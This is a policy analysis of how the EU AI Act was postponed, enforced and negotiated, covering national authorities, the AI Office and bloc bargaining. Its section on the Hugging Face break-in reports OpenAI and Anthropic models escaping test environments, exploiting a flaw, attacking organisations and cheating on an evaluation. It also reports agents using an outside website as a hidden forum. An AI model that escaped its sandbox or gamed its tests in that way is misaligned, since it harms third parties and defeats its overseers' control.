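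The high-risk duties are broad. For instance, a provider must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, but the law doesn't say how accurate a tool for reading X-rays has to be. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests. In 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by the end of April 2025. They missed that date, and in May 2026 it still wasn't certain that the standards would be ready by the duties' start date of 2 August, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* (2026).

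Technical committees draft the standards for the AI Act, and disagreements between governments did not cause the delay in producing them. Committee members are mostly experts from companies, universities and national standards bodies, who have to agree on how to measure things that had no standard measure before. Without the standards, a provider has to work out for itself what each duty requires.

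In the summer of 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause, but the Commission refused. On 23 September Denmark, then chairing the Council, sent the other governments a note confirming that the standards were delayed and asked whether this could justify a "pause". Agence Europe reported the governments' split under the headline *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Two months later, the Commission came to support postponement.

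### What the governments asked for

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to its own formal decision that adequate standards and guidance were available. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone tools and 12 months after it for AI built into products. Without that decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

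Many governments accepted the delay but disliked a start date that only the Commission could trigger. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document of 5 March, collects comments from 21 countries. In it, Germany argued that only fixed dates would let companies prepare, and Ireland and Estonia agreed.

Governments disagreed about how long the delay should be and what it should cover. Germany asked for 12 months for both groups of systems, which would have applied the rules to stand-alone tools from August 2027, four months earlier than the date the EU chose. Sweden strongly supported the later dates, and Denmark and Hungary also accepted them. Austria wanted the duties to begin on time and only the fines to be delayed, so that national authorities could advise companies and order corrections in the meantime. A few weeks earlier, Agence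 Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* had listed Germany and Denmark among the governments that wanted to keep the original timetable. Either the two governments changed position quickly or the article grouped several different positions together.

On several points the governments wanted stricter rules than the Commission had proposed:

- **Registration.** A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, although it falls in a listed area such as hiring, must enter it in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty and most governments wanted it back in simpler form. Italy argued that without the provider's reasons in the database, authorities could not tell which exemptions to examine first.
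- **Sensitive data.** The Commission wanted companies to be able to use data on matters such as health or ethnicity whenever this was "necessary" to detect bias in an AI system. The governments restored the older test of strict necessity. Only Sweden had supported the Commission's version without reservation.
- **Sexual images.** Spain proposed to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced such images in huge numbers. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the idea with caveats about drafting or timing, while Finland feared that any new ban would delay the law.

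Governments disagreed most sharply about marking AI-generated content. From 2 August 2026, providers must put machine-readable marks in the images, sound, video and text their systems produce, so that platforms and fact-checkers can identify this content. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months to comply. Poland called this extension "a key red line", citing the elections and the geopolitical situation. Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed it, while Germany asked for a year for systems used only by industry. Poland then offered a compromise of three months, with a longer wait before any fines.

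The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026. It included the two fixed dates, the new ban, simplified registration and strict necessity, but did not shorten the wait for the marking rules. The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law (2026), and chose Poland's compromise date of 2 November 2026 for the marking rules. The final law set the date at 2 December. Poland therefore got most of what it wanted through the Parliament after failing to get it in the Council.

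### The quarrel over AI in products

By the end of March, the Council and the Parliament had agreed on when the high-risk duties should begin. They still disagreed about which products the duties should cover, and the talks almost collapsed as a result.

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and several other product groups, on top of each product's own safety law. For cars, aircraft and some other groups, the duties apply only when the EU writes them into that product's safety law. The Parliament proposed treating every group this way. Manufacturers would then deal with one law per product, but protection would depend on how and when the EU revised a dozen different laws. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's senior negotiators on AI, opposed the idea and warned of "twelve separate compliance logics".

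Agence Europe reported that the opponents included Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary. Germany was on the other side. Siemens and other German manufacturers complained of double regulation, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised business leaders in April that he would push to free industrial AI from what he called a straitjacket. The Cypriot presidency offered the Parliament four possible compromises, but on 23 April Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening.

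The talks began on 28 April and broke down after 12 hours, around 2 a.m. (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). Negotiators also disagreed over the details of the ban on sexual images. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who took part for the Parliament, blamed the German conservatives and the far right. Her centre-right colleague Arba Kokalari blamed the governments for not being serious about cutting bureaucracy.

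Germany's behaviour came close to defection, since Merz was publicly campaigning against a position the Council had adopted a few weeks earlier. His campaign may have strengthened the Parliament's resistance, but it can't have caused the Parliament's position, because the Parliament had voted a month before. Germany also broke no rule, since a government that loses an argument in the Council is free to hope that the Parliament will win it.

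If the talks had failed for good, the original date of 2 August 2026 would have stood, and companies would have had to meet the high-risk requirements without standards and, in many countries, without an authority to turn to. Both institutions wanted to avoid that. Failure would have been worse for the side that wanted further changes than for governments such as Spain, which could accept the Act as it was. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said that his country favoured simplification but not deregulation.

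### The deal of May 2026 and the final law

On 30 April Markus Richter, a German state secretary, suggested moving only the industrial products. The deal negotiators reached on 7 May came close to this. Machinery moved to the indirect category, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028. Medical devices, toys and the other products stay under the Act. Under the new Article 2(13) of the Omnibus, however, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product's own law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI duties can be dropped.

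The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger people.

| Point in dispute | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk tools | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
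| High-risk AI in products | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI content by existing systems | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Registration of exempted systems | Dropped | Kept, simplified | Kept, simplified | Kept, simplified |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | If necessary | If strictly necessary | If strictly necessary | If strictly necessary |
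| Products with their own safety law | Act applies directly | Act applies directly | Product law comes first | Machinery moves out, others stay |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images | None | Yes | Yes | From 2 December 2026 |

A provider breaks the new ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material if it sells a system that is meant to produce either, or one that foreseeably produces either and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or company using a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

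The Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, about a month before the original deadline. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the presidency, said it showed Europe could act "with unity, ambition and speed", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### What division explains and what it doesn't

Raouna had a point about unity, although it is awkward for the EU's credibility. The governments postponed the high-risk duties because nearly all of them wanted to. Their disagreements led to fixed dates instead of a trigger and added about a week in May. If they had been more divided, the rules would have started on time, because the original date applied unless a majority changed it.

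Governments caused only one of the problems that the Omnibus preamble gives as reasons for delay, the late setup of national authorities, and they did so more through neglect than open disagreement.

Worry about competitiveness influenced both episodes. In 2023 it set three governments against the others, but by 2025 most governments and the Commission shared it, so it no longer divided them much. Lobbying also influenced both episodes. Companies had wanted a pause and got one, but many wanted much more. In *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Bracy quotes the industry association DIGITALEUROPE calling the deal a "missed opportunity" for makers of medical devices, while the consumer organisation BEUC complained that it removed critical systems from the rules. President Donald Trump's threat in August 2025 of tariffs over foreign digital rules may have made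 a postponement more attractive, but the standards were already late by then.

Disagreements among governments affected the substance of the rules more than their timing. Without the joint paper of 2023, risk duties might have applied to more models. Machinery would probably have stayed under the Act if Germany had not campaigned in 2026, since many governments opposed any change. Both times, the dissenting governments got a modest part of what they asked for. The governments that wanted stricter rules also won on registration, sensitive data and sexual images, partly because the Parliament agreed with them.

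Austria proposed beginning on time and postponing only the fines, but did not find enough support. Its proposal would have done less damage to the Act's credibility. Companies that had prepared would have lost nothing, and authorities could have started learning the work.

The delay will also have effects beyond the new start dates, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The duties for stand-alone tools now start 16 months later, which gives companies that much longer to sell hiring or credit-scoring tools that may never have to comply. Spain asked for all high-risk systems already on the market to comply by 2 August 2030, but the final law sets that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities.

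## Do member states carry out the rules they have agreed?

The governments that passed the AI Act each agreed to name, by 2 August 2025, the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority that would enforce it. According to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule one week before the deadline, and many had announced nothing.

Progress since then has been slow. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight of a possible 27 entries, Marcelin reported. According to the Future of Life Institute's count on 17 June 2026, nine governments had named both authorities, 12 had named one or were still working on a bill or an announcement, and six had named none. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia, which together have about a fifth of the EU's population. France, Germany, Spain and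 Poland were all in the middle group.

The count of nine may be too high. The institute counts Denmark as complete because a Danish law named three authorities in 2025. But when new duties took effect in August 2026, including one to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, Denmark had not appointed a supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The 2025 law probably covered only the rules that applied at the time.

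Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking the Act's bans. In a country without an authority, nobody can impose these fines or receive complaints.

All 27 governments have completed an easier task, telling the Commission which of their bodies protect fundamental rights and may ask to see documents about high-risk AI. Austria listed 19 such bodies and Belgium 20, though neither had a market surveillance authority in June. Listing an existing ombudsman or data protection office takes almost no effort, whereas setting up a market surveillance authority requires a law, a budget and people who can examine an AI system.

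### One law and 27 administrations

The Act lets governments decide how many authorities to have and where to put them. The Future of Life Institute's country notes show how widely governments' choices differ.

| Country | Market surveillance | Notifying authority | Status in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | The same commissioner | In place |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | National accreditation authority | In place |
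| Italy | National cybersecurity agency | Agency for Digital Italy | In place |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Two ministers and two regulators | In place |
| Slovenia | Communications agency and others | Five bodies, depending on the type of AI | In place |
| Netherlands | Ten sector regulators | The same ten | Bill published in April 2026 |
| Poland | A new AI commission | Minister of Digitalisation | Passed by the lower house |

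A company with one hiring tool could therefore deal with a single commissioner in Cyprus but any of several regulators in Ireland. A bank supervisor that takes on AI has the advantage of already knowing banks, while a single agency can gather its few technical experts in one place. Ireland was among the few countries that said they were fully ready in September 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*). It has since planned a national AI office to coordinate its 15 bodies.

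*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 such bodies in 30 countries, the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In its count, 67% of the countries spread the work over existing regulators and about 27% concentrate it in one main agency. The map is a rough guide, because it lists the Netherlands as having one main agency, although the Dutch bill divides the work among ten regulators, and includes countries such as Austria and Belgium that had not formally appointed anyone as of June.

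Fines also vary between countries. According to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act fixes the maximum amounts, but each government writes its own rules on penalties, which were also due by August 2025. Governments decide how far an authority may fine other public bodies, so a city council that misuses AI might be fined in one country but not in a neighbouring one. In a few countries, including Denmark, courts impose the fines.

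Budgets are the hardest part to compare. The Act requires "adequate" money and staff but sets no minimum, and governments must report on both to the Commission every two years. A ministry can formally comply with only a few officials. Zenner counted 18 tasks that governments had to complete between November 2024 and August 2026 just to set up the system.

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel has mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the AI Act. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) concludes that enforcement is now a bigger test of the single market than diverging national rules. The Act's drafters feared 27 different AI laws, but 27 administrations may now apply the same law differently.

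### Unwilling, unable or unsure

Researchers disagree about why governments break rules they have accepted. Some think governments comply when they expect to lose more by being caught than by complying, so they recommend closer monitoring and higher penalties. Others follow Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most governments intend to keep their promises, and that those that fail usually lack money or staff, need more time, or read an ambiguous text differently. On this view, threats achieve little, and help or a clearer text achieves more.

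The EU is a good place to study why states break rules they have agreed, because the Commission keeps records of suspected breaches. Börzel, Hofmann, Panke and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, analysed more than 6,300 violations of EU law and found that both political power and administrative capacity affected compliance. Politically powerful states broke the rules most often, which suggests that they could withstand the consequences. Small states with efficient civil services complied best. Among the powerful states, Britain, with its more efficient civil service, complied far better than Italy.

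The Commission's records of breaches cover only those it noticed and chose to pursue. For *Complying with Europe* (2005), Falkner, Treib, Hartlapp and colleagues checked for themselves how 15 countries had carried out six EU labour laws, which gave 90 cases. In more than two-thirds of them, governments were at least two years late in getting their national law essentially right. Governments that had lost the argument in Brussels sometimes resisted at home, but this explained only a small part of the delay. Overworked ministries, quarrels between coalition partners and confusion about the text explained more. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, governments complied largely out of habit. In countries such as Greece and Portugal, officials often did nothing until the Commission complained.

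In *Why Noncompliance* (2021), Börzel found that breaches of EU law have declined since the 1990s, even though the EU took in many new members and passed many new laws. She also found that neither the newer members in central and eastern Europe nor the governments most critical of the EU were the main offenders.

The record on naming AI authorities fits this research fairly well. In the 2026 negotiations, Austria, Belgium, Greece, Spain and Poland had all resisted some of the proposed delays. In June, Austria, Belgium and Greece had no AI authority, and Spain and Poland were still passing their laws. Hungary and Denmark, which had accepted a later start for the high-risk duties, had named theirs. Resentment at losing a vote can't explain this pattern, because the late governments were often the ones that wanted stricter rules.

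Size explains only part of the delay. Of the EU's six largest countries, only Italy had finished, but the six countries that had named no authority are all small or middle-sized, and one of them, Estonia, is known for its efficient digital administration. National politics probably explains some of the rest. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the next cabinet did not adopt a bill until February 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties must also have made the matter look less urgent, although it did not excuse governments from appointing authorities.

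Appointing an authority is also weak evidence that a state is willing to carry out the rules. Hungary met the requirement by decree, giving the job to a government minister, although the Act says these authorities must work independently.

### What a late government risks

The Commission can take a government to court for breaking EU law. It first sends a letter of formal notice, usually with two months to reply, and then a formal opinion. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can refer the case to the Court of Justice. Governments are late so often that a letter causes them little embarrassment. On 25 September 2026 the Commission sent a batch of these letters over late national laws, including letters to 18 countries, Finland and Sweden among them, about electricity rules alone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines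 on key reforms* (2026).

The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over missing AI authorities. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which required each country to appoint a coordinator by 17 February 2024. In May 2025, the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to court because they had not appointed one or had not given it the necessary powers. Of these five countries, only Cyprus had everything in place in the June 2026 count of AI authorities.

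Fines are not much of a threat to governments that are slow to carry out the AI Act. When a government fails to report that it has written an EU directive into national law, the Court of Justice can fine it in the first judgment. The AI Act is a regulation, which doesn't need to be written into national law, so that rule does not apply. The Commission would have to win a case, wait to see whether the government obeyed, and then win a second case before the Court could fine it. A government can therefore probably appoint an authority several years late without paying anything.

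### Privacy law and the home-state authority

Every member state has an authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the law's "one-stop shop" rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU office leads any case that crosses borders. Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have their main EU offices in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most cases against the largest technology firms.

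On 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect, the campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish authority led both cases and announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Its draft had accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for a lack of openness with users. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, where the authorities settle such disputes by vote, overruled the Irish authority. The final fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. In 2021 the Irish authority had also fined WhatsApp €225 million after the board intervened, having first proposed €30 million to €50 million.

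The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Ireland's data protection authority disputed the method, and the figure covers the early years, before the large decisions. By January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper, Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion of the €5.9 billion in GDPR fines issued across Europe. Critics reply that Ireland imposed several of the largest fines only because other countries insisted.

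Ireland's economy depends heavily on these companies, which gives its government a motive to be lenient, but the evidence doesn't show that this motive drove how the cases were handled. The authority was small when the GDPR began to apply, its cases raised new legal questions, and companies with excellent lawyers contested every step. All three explanations of non-compliance fit, and they look alike from outside. The EU has since passed a law with deadlines for cross-border privacy cases, but it applies only from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

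The AI Act avoids the Irish bottleneck in two ways. A single office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. High-risk systems have no lead authority, so any country's authority can act against a dangerous system on its own market and then notify the others. They must follow unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides. A lenient home authority therefore can't shield a company, but a national authority still has to start the case. Countries without an authority can't do this, and authorities with few staff will be tempted to wait for a neighbour to go first.

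### The 5G security toolbox

In January 2020, EU governments agreed on a "toolbox" of measures to secure 5G mobile networks. The most sensitive was to restrict "high-risk suppliers", which in practice meant the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The toolbox was voluntary because governments insist on keeping control of their own national security.

More than three years later, in June 2023, the Commission reported that 24 of the 27 countries had adopted or were preparing laws that let them assess suppliers. Only ten had used such powers to restrict or exclude a high-risk supplier. German operators had bought a great deal of Huawei equipment. In July 2024 they agreed with the government to remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the Commission gave up on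 voluntary measures and proposed a law that would make removal compulsory.

No court or fines enforced the toolbox, so governments' behaviour shows their preferences more directly than it does under the GDPR. Most took the easy step of passing a law that gave them the power to act. Far fewer took the harder step of ordering their own phone companies to remove working equipment, which risked Chinese retaliation. Counting the laws passed would have made the toolbox look like a success, and counts of AI authorities have the same weakness.

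### Hungary's facial-recognition law

When member states fail to carry out agreed rules, the cause is usually neglect, but Hungary passed legislation that appears to contradict the AI Act. In March 2025 its parliament banned public events that conflict with the country's "child protection" law, which restricts the depiction of homosexuality. The ban was aimed at the Budapest Pride march. The same package let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, and extended its use to all petty offences. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

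Six weeks earlier, the AI Act's ban on police using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places had taken effect. The ban has exceptions for serious matters such as terrorism or a missing child, but none for attending a banned march. Whether it covered Hungary's system depends on how quickly police ran the searches. The Act counts short delays as real time, so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. If officers compare photographs with a database days later, the Act treats the system as high-risk instead of banning it. The Act then requires a court or similar authority to approve each search, except one to identify a suspect for the first time. This requirement is among the high-risk rules that the EU postponed to December 2027.

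The Commission said it was assessing the law. Seventeen governments called on it in May 2025 to use all its legal tools against Hungary, and Ursula von der Leyen urged Budapest to let the march go ahead. But no case under the AI Act had begun when the march took place on 28 June. At least 100,000 people attended, and the police announced they would not fine the participants.

The turnout did more to frustrate the law than the EU did. The Commission's only remedy was to sue Hungary, which takes years, because national authorities and fines for banned practices were not due until August 2025. The case also depended on a technical detail that the Hungarian authorities knew and the Commission did not. Even so, other governments will have noticed that Hungary openly passed a law many lawyers considered illegal under the EU's newest technology rules, and that the response was an "assessment".

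### Enforcement from Brussels

None of these problems should arise with general-purpose AI models, because national authorities have no part in supervising them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order independent evaluations of a model, with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office can usually fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Companies can also be fined for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

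The Office made its first formal requests for information within a month. In late August it sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. It asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. A company that doesn't answer receives a second request and can then face a fine.

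This was quick by GDPR standards, and no government could slow it down. France can't protect Mistral by understaffing a French regulator.

The Office itself has few staff. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission announced 38 additional staff for the Office on 31 July, according to McNeil's Associated Press report, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But the New York Times, as summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit in late September. Most of the new staff either worked on other parts of the Act or had not yet joined the unit. The Czech site AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks have asked for 160 people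 by 2030. It expects the Office to act on complaints in the meantime instead of checking companies systematically.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Office faced its first real test before its powers took effect. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on the evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

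The AI Act was supposed to deal with this kind of event, since the Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must reduce. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers interviewed about the cases think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

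The AI Act's text gives the Commission some counterarguments. Article 55 tells providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and that word would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, although OpenAI had not intended to test anything there. If one of the two models was already on sale, its provider's duties applied to it in the laboratory too. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

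The duty to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay is no clearer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required it to, but warns that similar incidents may not be reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions deaths, serious damage to health or property, disrupted critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, and a break-in at a software company does not clearly fit any of these.

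In September, outside security researchers revealed a second incident, in which OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported it. The company said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for a flaw to exploit. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI interprets the duty to report narrowly. With central enforcement, the EU has one interpretation of the law instead of 27 national ones, but companies can still dispute it.

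OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Office documents voluntarily, and when the Office found these insufficient, it sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

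### Budgets and political will

Having one enforcer instead of 27 prevents companies from choosing a lenient home authority and avoids gaps where a country has no authority. But the AI Office still depends on the same governments. The Council and the Parliament set the EU's budget each year, and governments nominate the commissioners who take the most important decisions. A government that wants mild enforcement can no longer underfund its own regulator to get it, but it can oppose a larger EU budget or complain to the Commission that a case would harm investment.

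The Commission's own commitment is uncertain. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners were undecided about regulating AI more strictly because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow. Staff and budget limits had already hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, several research groups asked for the Act's full range of penalties, from evaluations to removal from the market. They also wanted the Office to be able to check companies' declarations about matters such as computing power, because the strictest duties depend on them.

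The Commission, however, has a long record of fining American technology companies under competition law, including billions of euros in a single week in July 2026. It has been slower to enforce newer laws. It alone supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. It opened its case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and imposed a first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that open this winter would produce a decision around the end of 2028, by which time both companies will have replaced the escaped models several times.

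## Does a bloc bargain better with outsiders when it speaks with one voice?

Foreign governments know that the Commission worries about the economic and geopolitical damage stricter AI rules could do. They can press the EU as a whole or its members one at a time.

The political scientist Sophie Meunier argues in *What Single Voice?* (2000) that unity helps a bloc only in some kinds of negotiation. She quotes a broader claim from France's 1992 referendum on the treaty that created the EU, when supporters campaigned with the slogan "Let's unite. And the world will listen to us."

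### Two opposed arguments

The case for unity is partly that access to the whole EU market is worth far more to a foreign exporter than access to any one country's. Also, if members negotiate separately, an outsider can start with the government that most wants a deal and use that agreement to press the others. Each government that signs makes it harder for the rest to hold out.

The American economist Thomas Schelling made the opposite case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator's power, he wrote, often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". If everyone can see that her own side will reject any deal below a certain level, the other party has to meet that level or accept having no deal. American trade negotiators use this tactic when they remind foreigners that Congress may reject an agreement.

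In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam turned this idea into a general account of diplomacy. He argued that negotiators play a two-level game, bargaining both with foreigners and with the people at home who must approve the result. He called the agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A large win-set makes a deal more likely, because it probably overlaps with what the other side can accept, but it also encourages the other side to ask for more. A small win-set forces the other side to concede more, but if it is too small there is no deal.

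Limits on what a negotiator can concede help only if the other side believes in them and prefers a modest deal to none. Meunier reports that researchers who looked for this tactic in real negotiations concluded that governments had not used it much. EU negotiators dislike such limits. Hugo Paemen, the EU's chief negotiator in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks from 1986 to 1993, complained that the position all member states could accept left him little to offer. Ministers' debates revealed his bottom line, and he could not move quickly in the final hours.

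### A rule of 80 and an outsider that wants 0

Meunier's answer depends mainly on which side wants to change the status quo. In the earlier example, the three governments want a strictness of 20, 60 and 80. Suppose their bloc already has a rule of 80, and an outsider whose companies must obey it wants 0.

Under unanimity, the strict government keeps the rule at 80. Under a two-thirds majority, the other two can loosen it, and in Meunier's model the bloc then settles on 60, the level preferred by the government with the deciding vote. The outsider does even better if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The moderate government, which prefers 60, finds 40 no worse than 80, so it would vote for an offer just above 40.

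In other cases, the outsider has no rule and wants none, but the bloc wants it to adopt one. Under unanimity, the bloc needs the lenient government's consent before it can demand anything. The outsider can try to secure that government's veto by offering, for example, a large public contract or a favour on defence. Under majority voting, the bloc can make the demand without that government's consent, but the outsider can still refuse. The voting rule affects the result only if the bloc can impose a serious penalty for refusing, for instance by closing its market.

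| | Any member can veto | Two of three members decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloc defends a rule of 80 against an outsider that wants 0 | Rule stays at 80 | Rule falls to 60, or to just above 40 if the outsider makes the final offer |
| Bloc wants an outsider without a rule to adopt one | One member can stop the demand | Demand goes ahead, but the outsider yields only if refusing is expensive |

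A veto therefore protects existing rules and obstructs new ones. The AI Act is less protected because a qualified majority can loosen it, though a blocking minority or the Parliament can still refuse any change. The EU has no common rule on military AI, so a veto there can only obstruct new rules.

The negotiator's freedom has a similar effect. A negotiator who must report home before each concession can refuse credibly, while one with a broad mandate can close a deal more easily but finds it harder to refuse.

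Meunier measures a bloc's bargaining power by how little its opponent gets, so a bloc that keeps its existing rule counts as strong even if most members would prefer a different one. In that case, the member with the veto gains. She also assumes that the outsider has no internal politics and that neither side can refuse to negotiate.

Internal disagreement strengthens a bloc only if outsiders cannot get around it. Meunier and Nicolaïdis (2006), in *The European Union as a conflicted trade power*, argue that the EU has won more in trade talks because its members disagree but must negotiate as one. Speaking with "one voice" can mean that all members want the same thing or that only one negotiator may sign. Schelling's argument, that a negotiator constrained at home can win more concessions, requires only the second.

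### Farm subsidies, public contracts and air routes

Meunier tested her model on three disputes with the United States. The farm dispute is the most instructive because the EU's decision rule changed during the talks.

In the Uruguay Round, the United States wanted Europe to cut its farm subsidies. France wanted to keep them, while Britain and the Netherlands were happy to see them shrink. In 1992 the United States threatened a 200% tariff on $300 million of European food, aimed mainly at French products. That November the Commission's negotiators, who had unusual freedom at the time, agreed at Blair House that Europe would cut the volume of its subsidised exports by 21% and spending on them by 36% over six years.

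France spent much of 1993 trying to undo the deal, and it won over Germany. In September, ministers decided to monitor the Commission's negotiators constantly and to approve the final result by consensus, which restored the French veto. The Americans had refused to reopen the agreement but gave way in December, days before their negotiators' special authority from Congress ran out. The new terms let Europe export eight million more tons of subsidised grain.

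Europe's position hardened when the veto returned, as the model predicts. But a new French government, elected in March 1993, had campaigned against the Blair House agreement, and the American deadline would have put pressure on Washington under any voting rule. The case therefore supports the model but doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule.

In its dispute with the United States over public contracts, the EU was the side demanding change. American law gave domestic suppliers a price advantage of at least 6% in federal purchases. In 1990 the EU adopted a 3% preference for its own suppliers in sectors such as energy and telecommunications, which it offered to drop in return for access to American contracts. Germany opposed the preference from the start and could probably have blocked it if the decision had required unanimity. The United States tried sanctions, then announced in June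 1993 that Germany had agreed, under a 1954 treaty, to ignore the preference for American telecommunications firms. The Commission called the arrangement illegal, and the other members kept the preference. In April 1994 the United States accepted several of the EU's demands.

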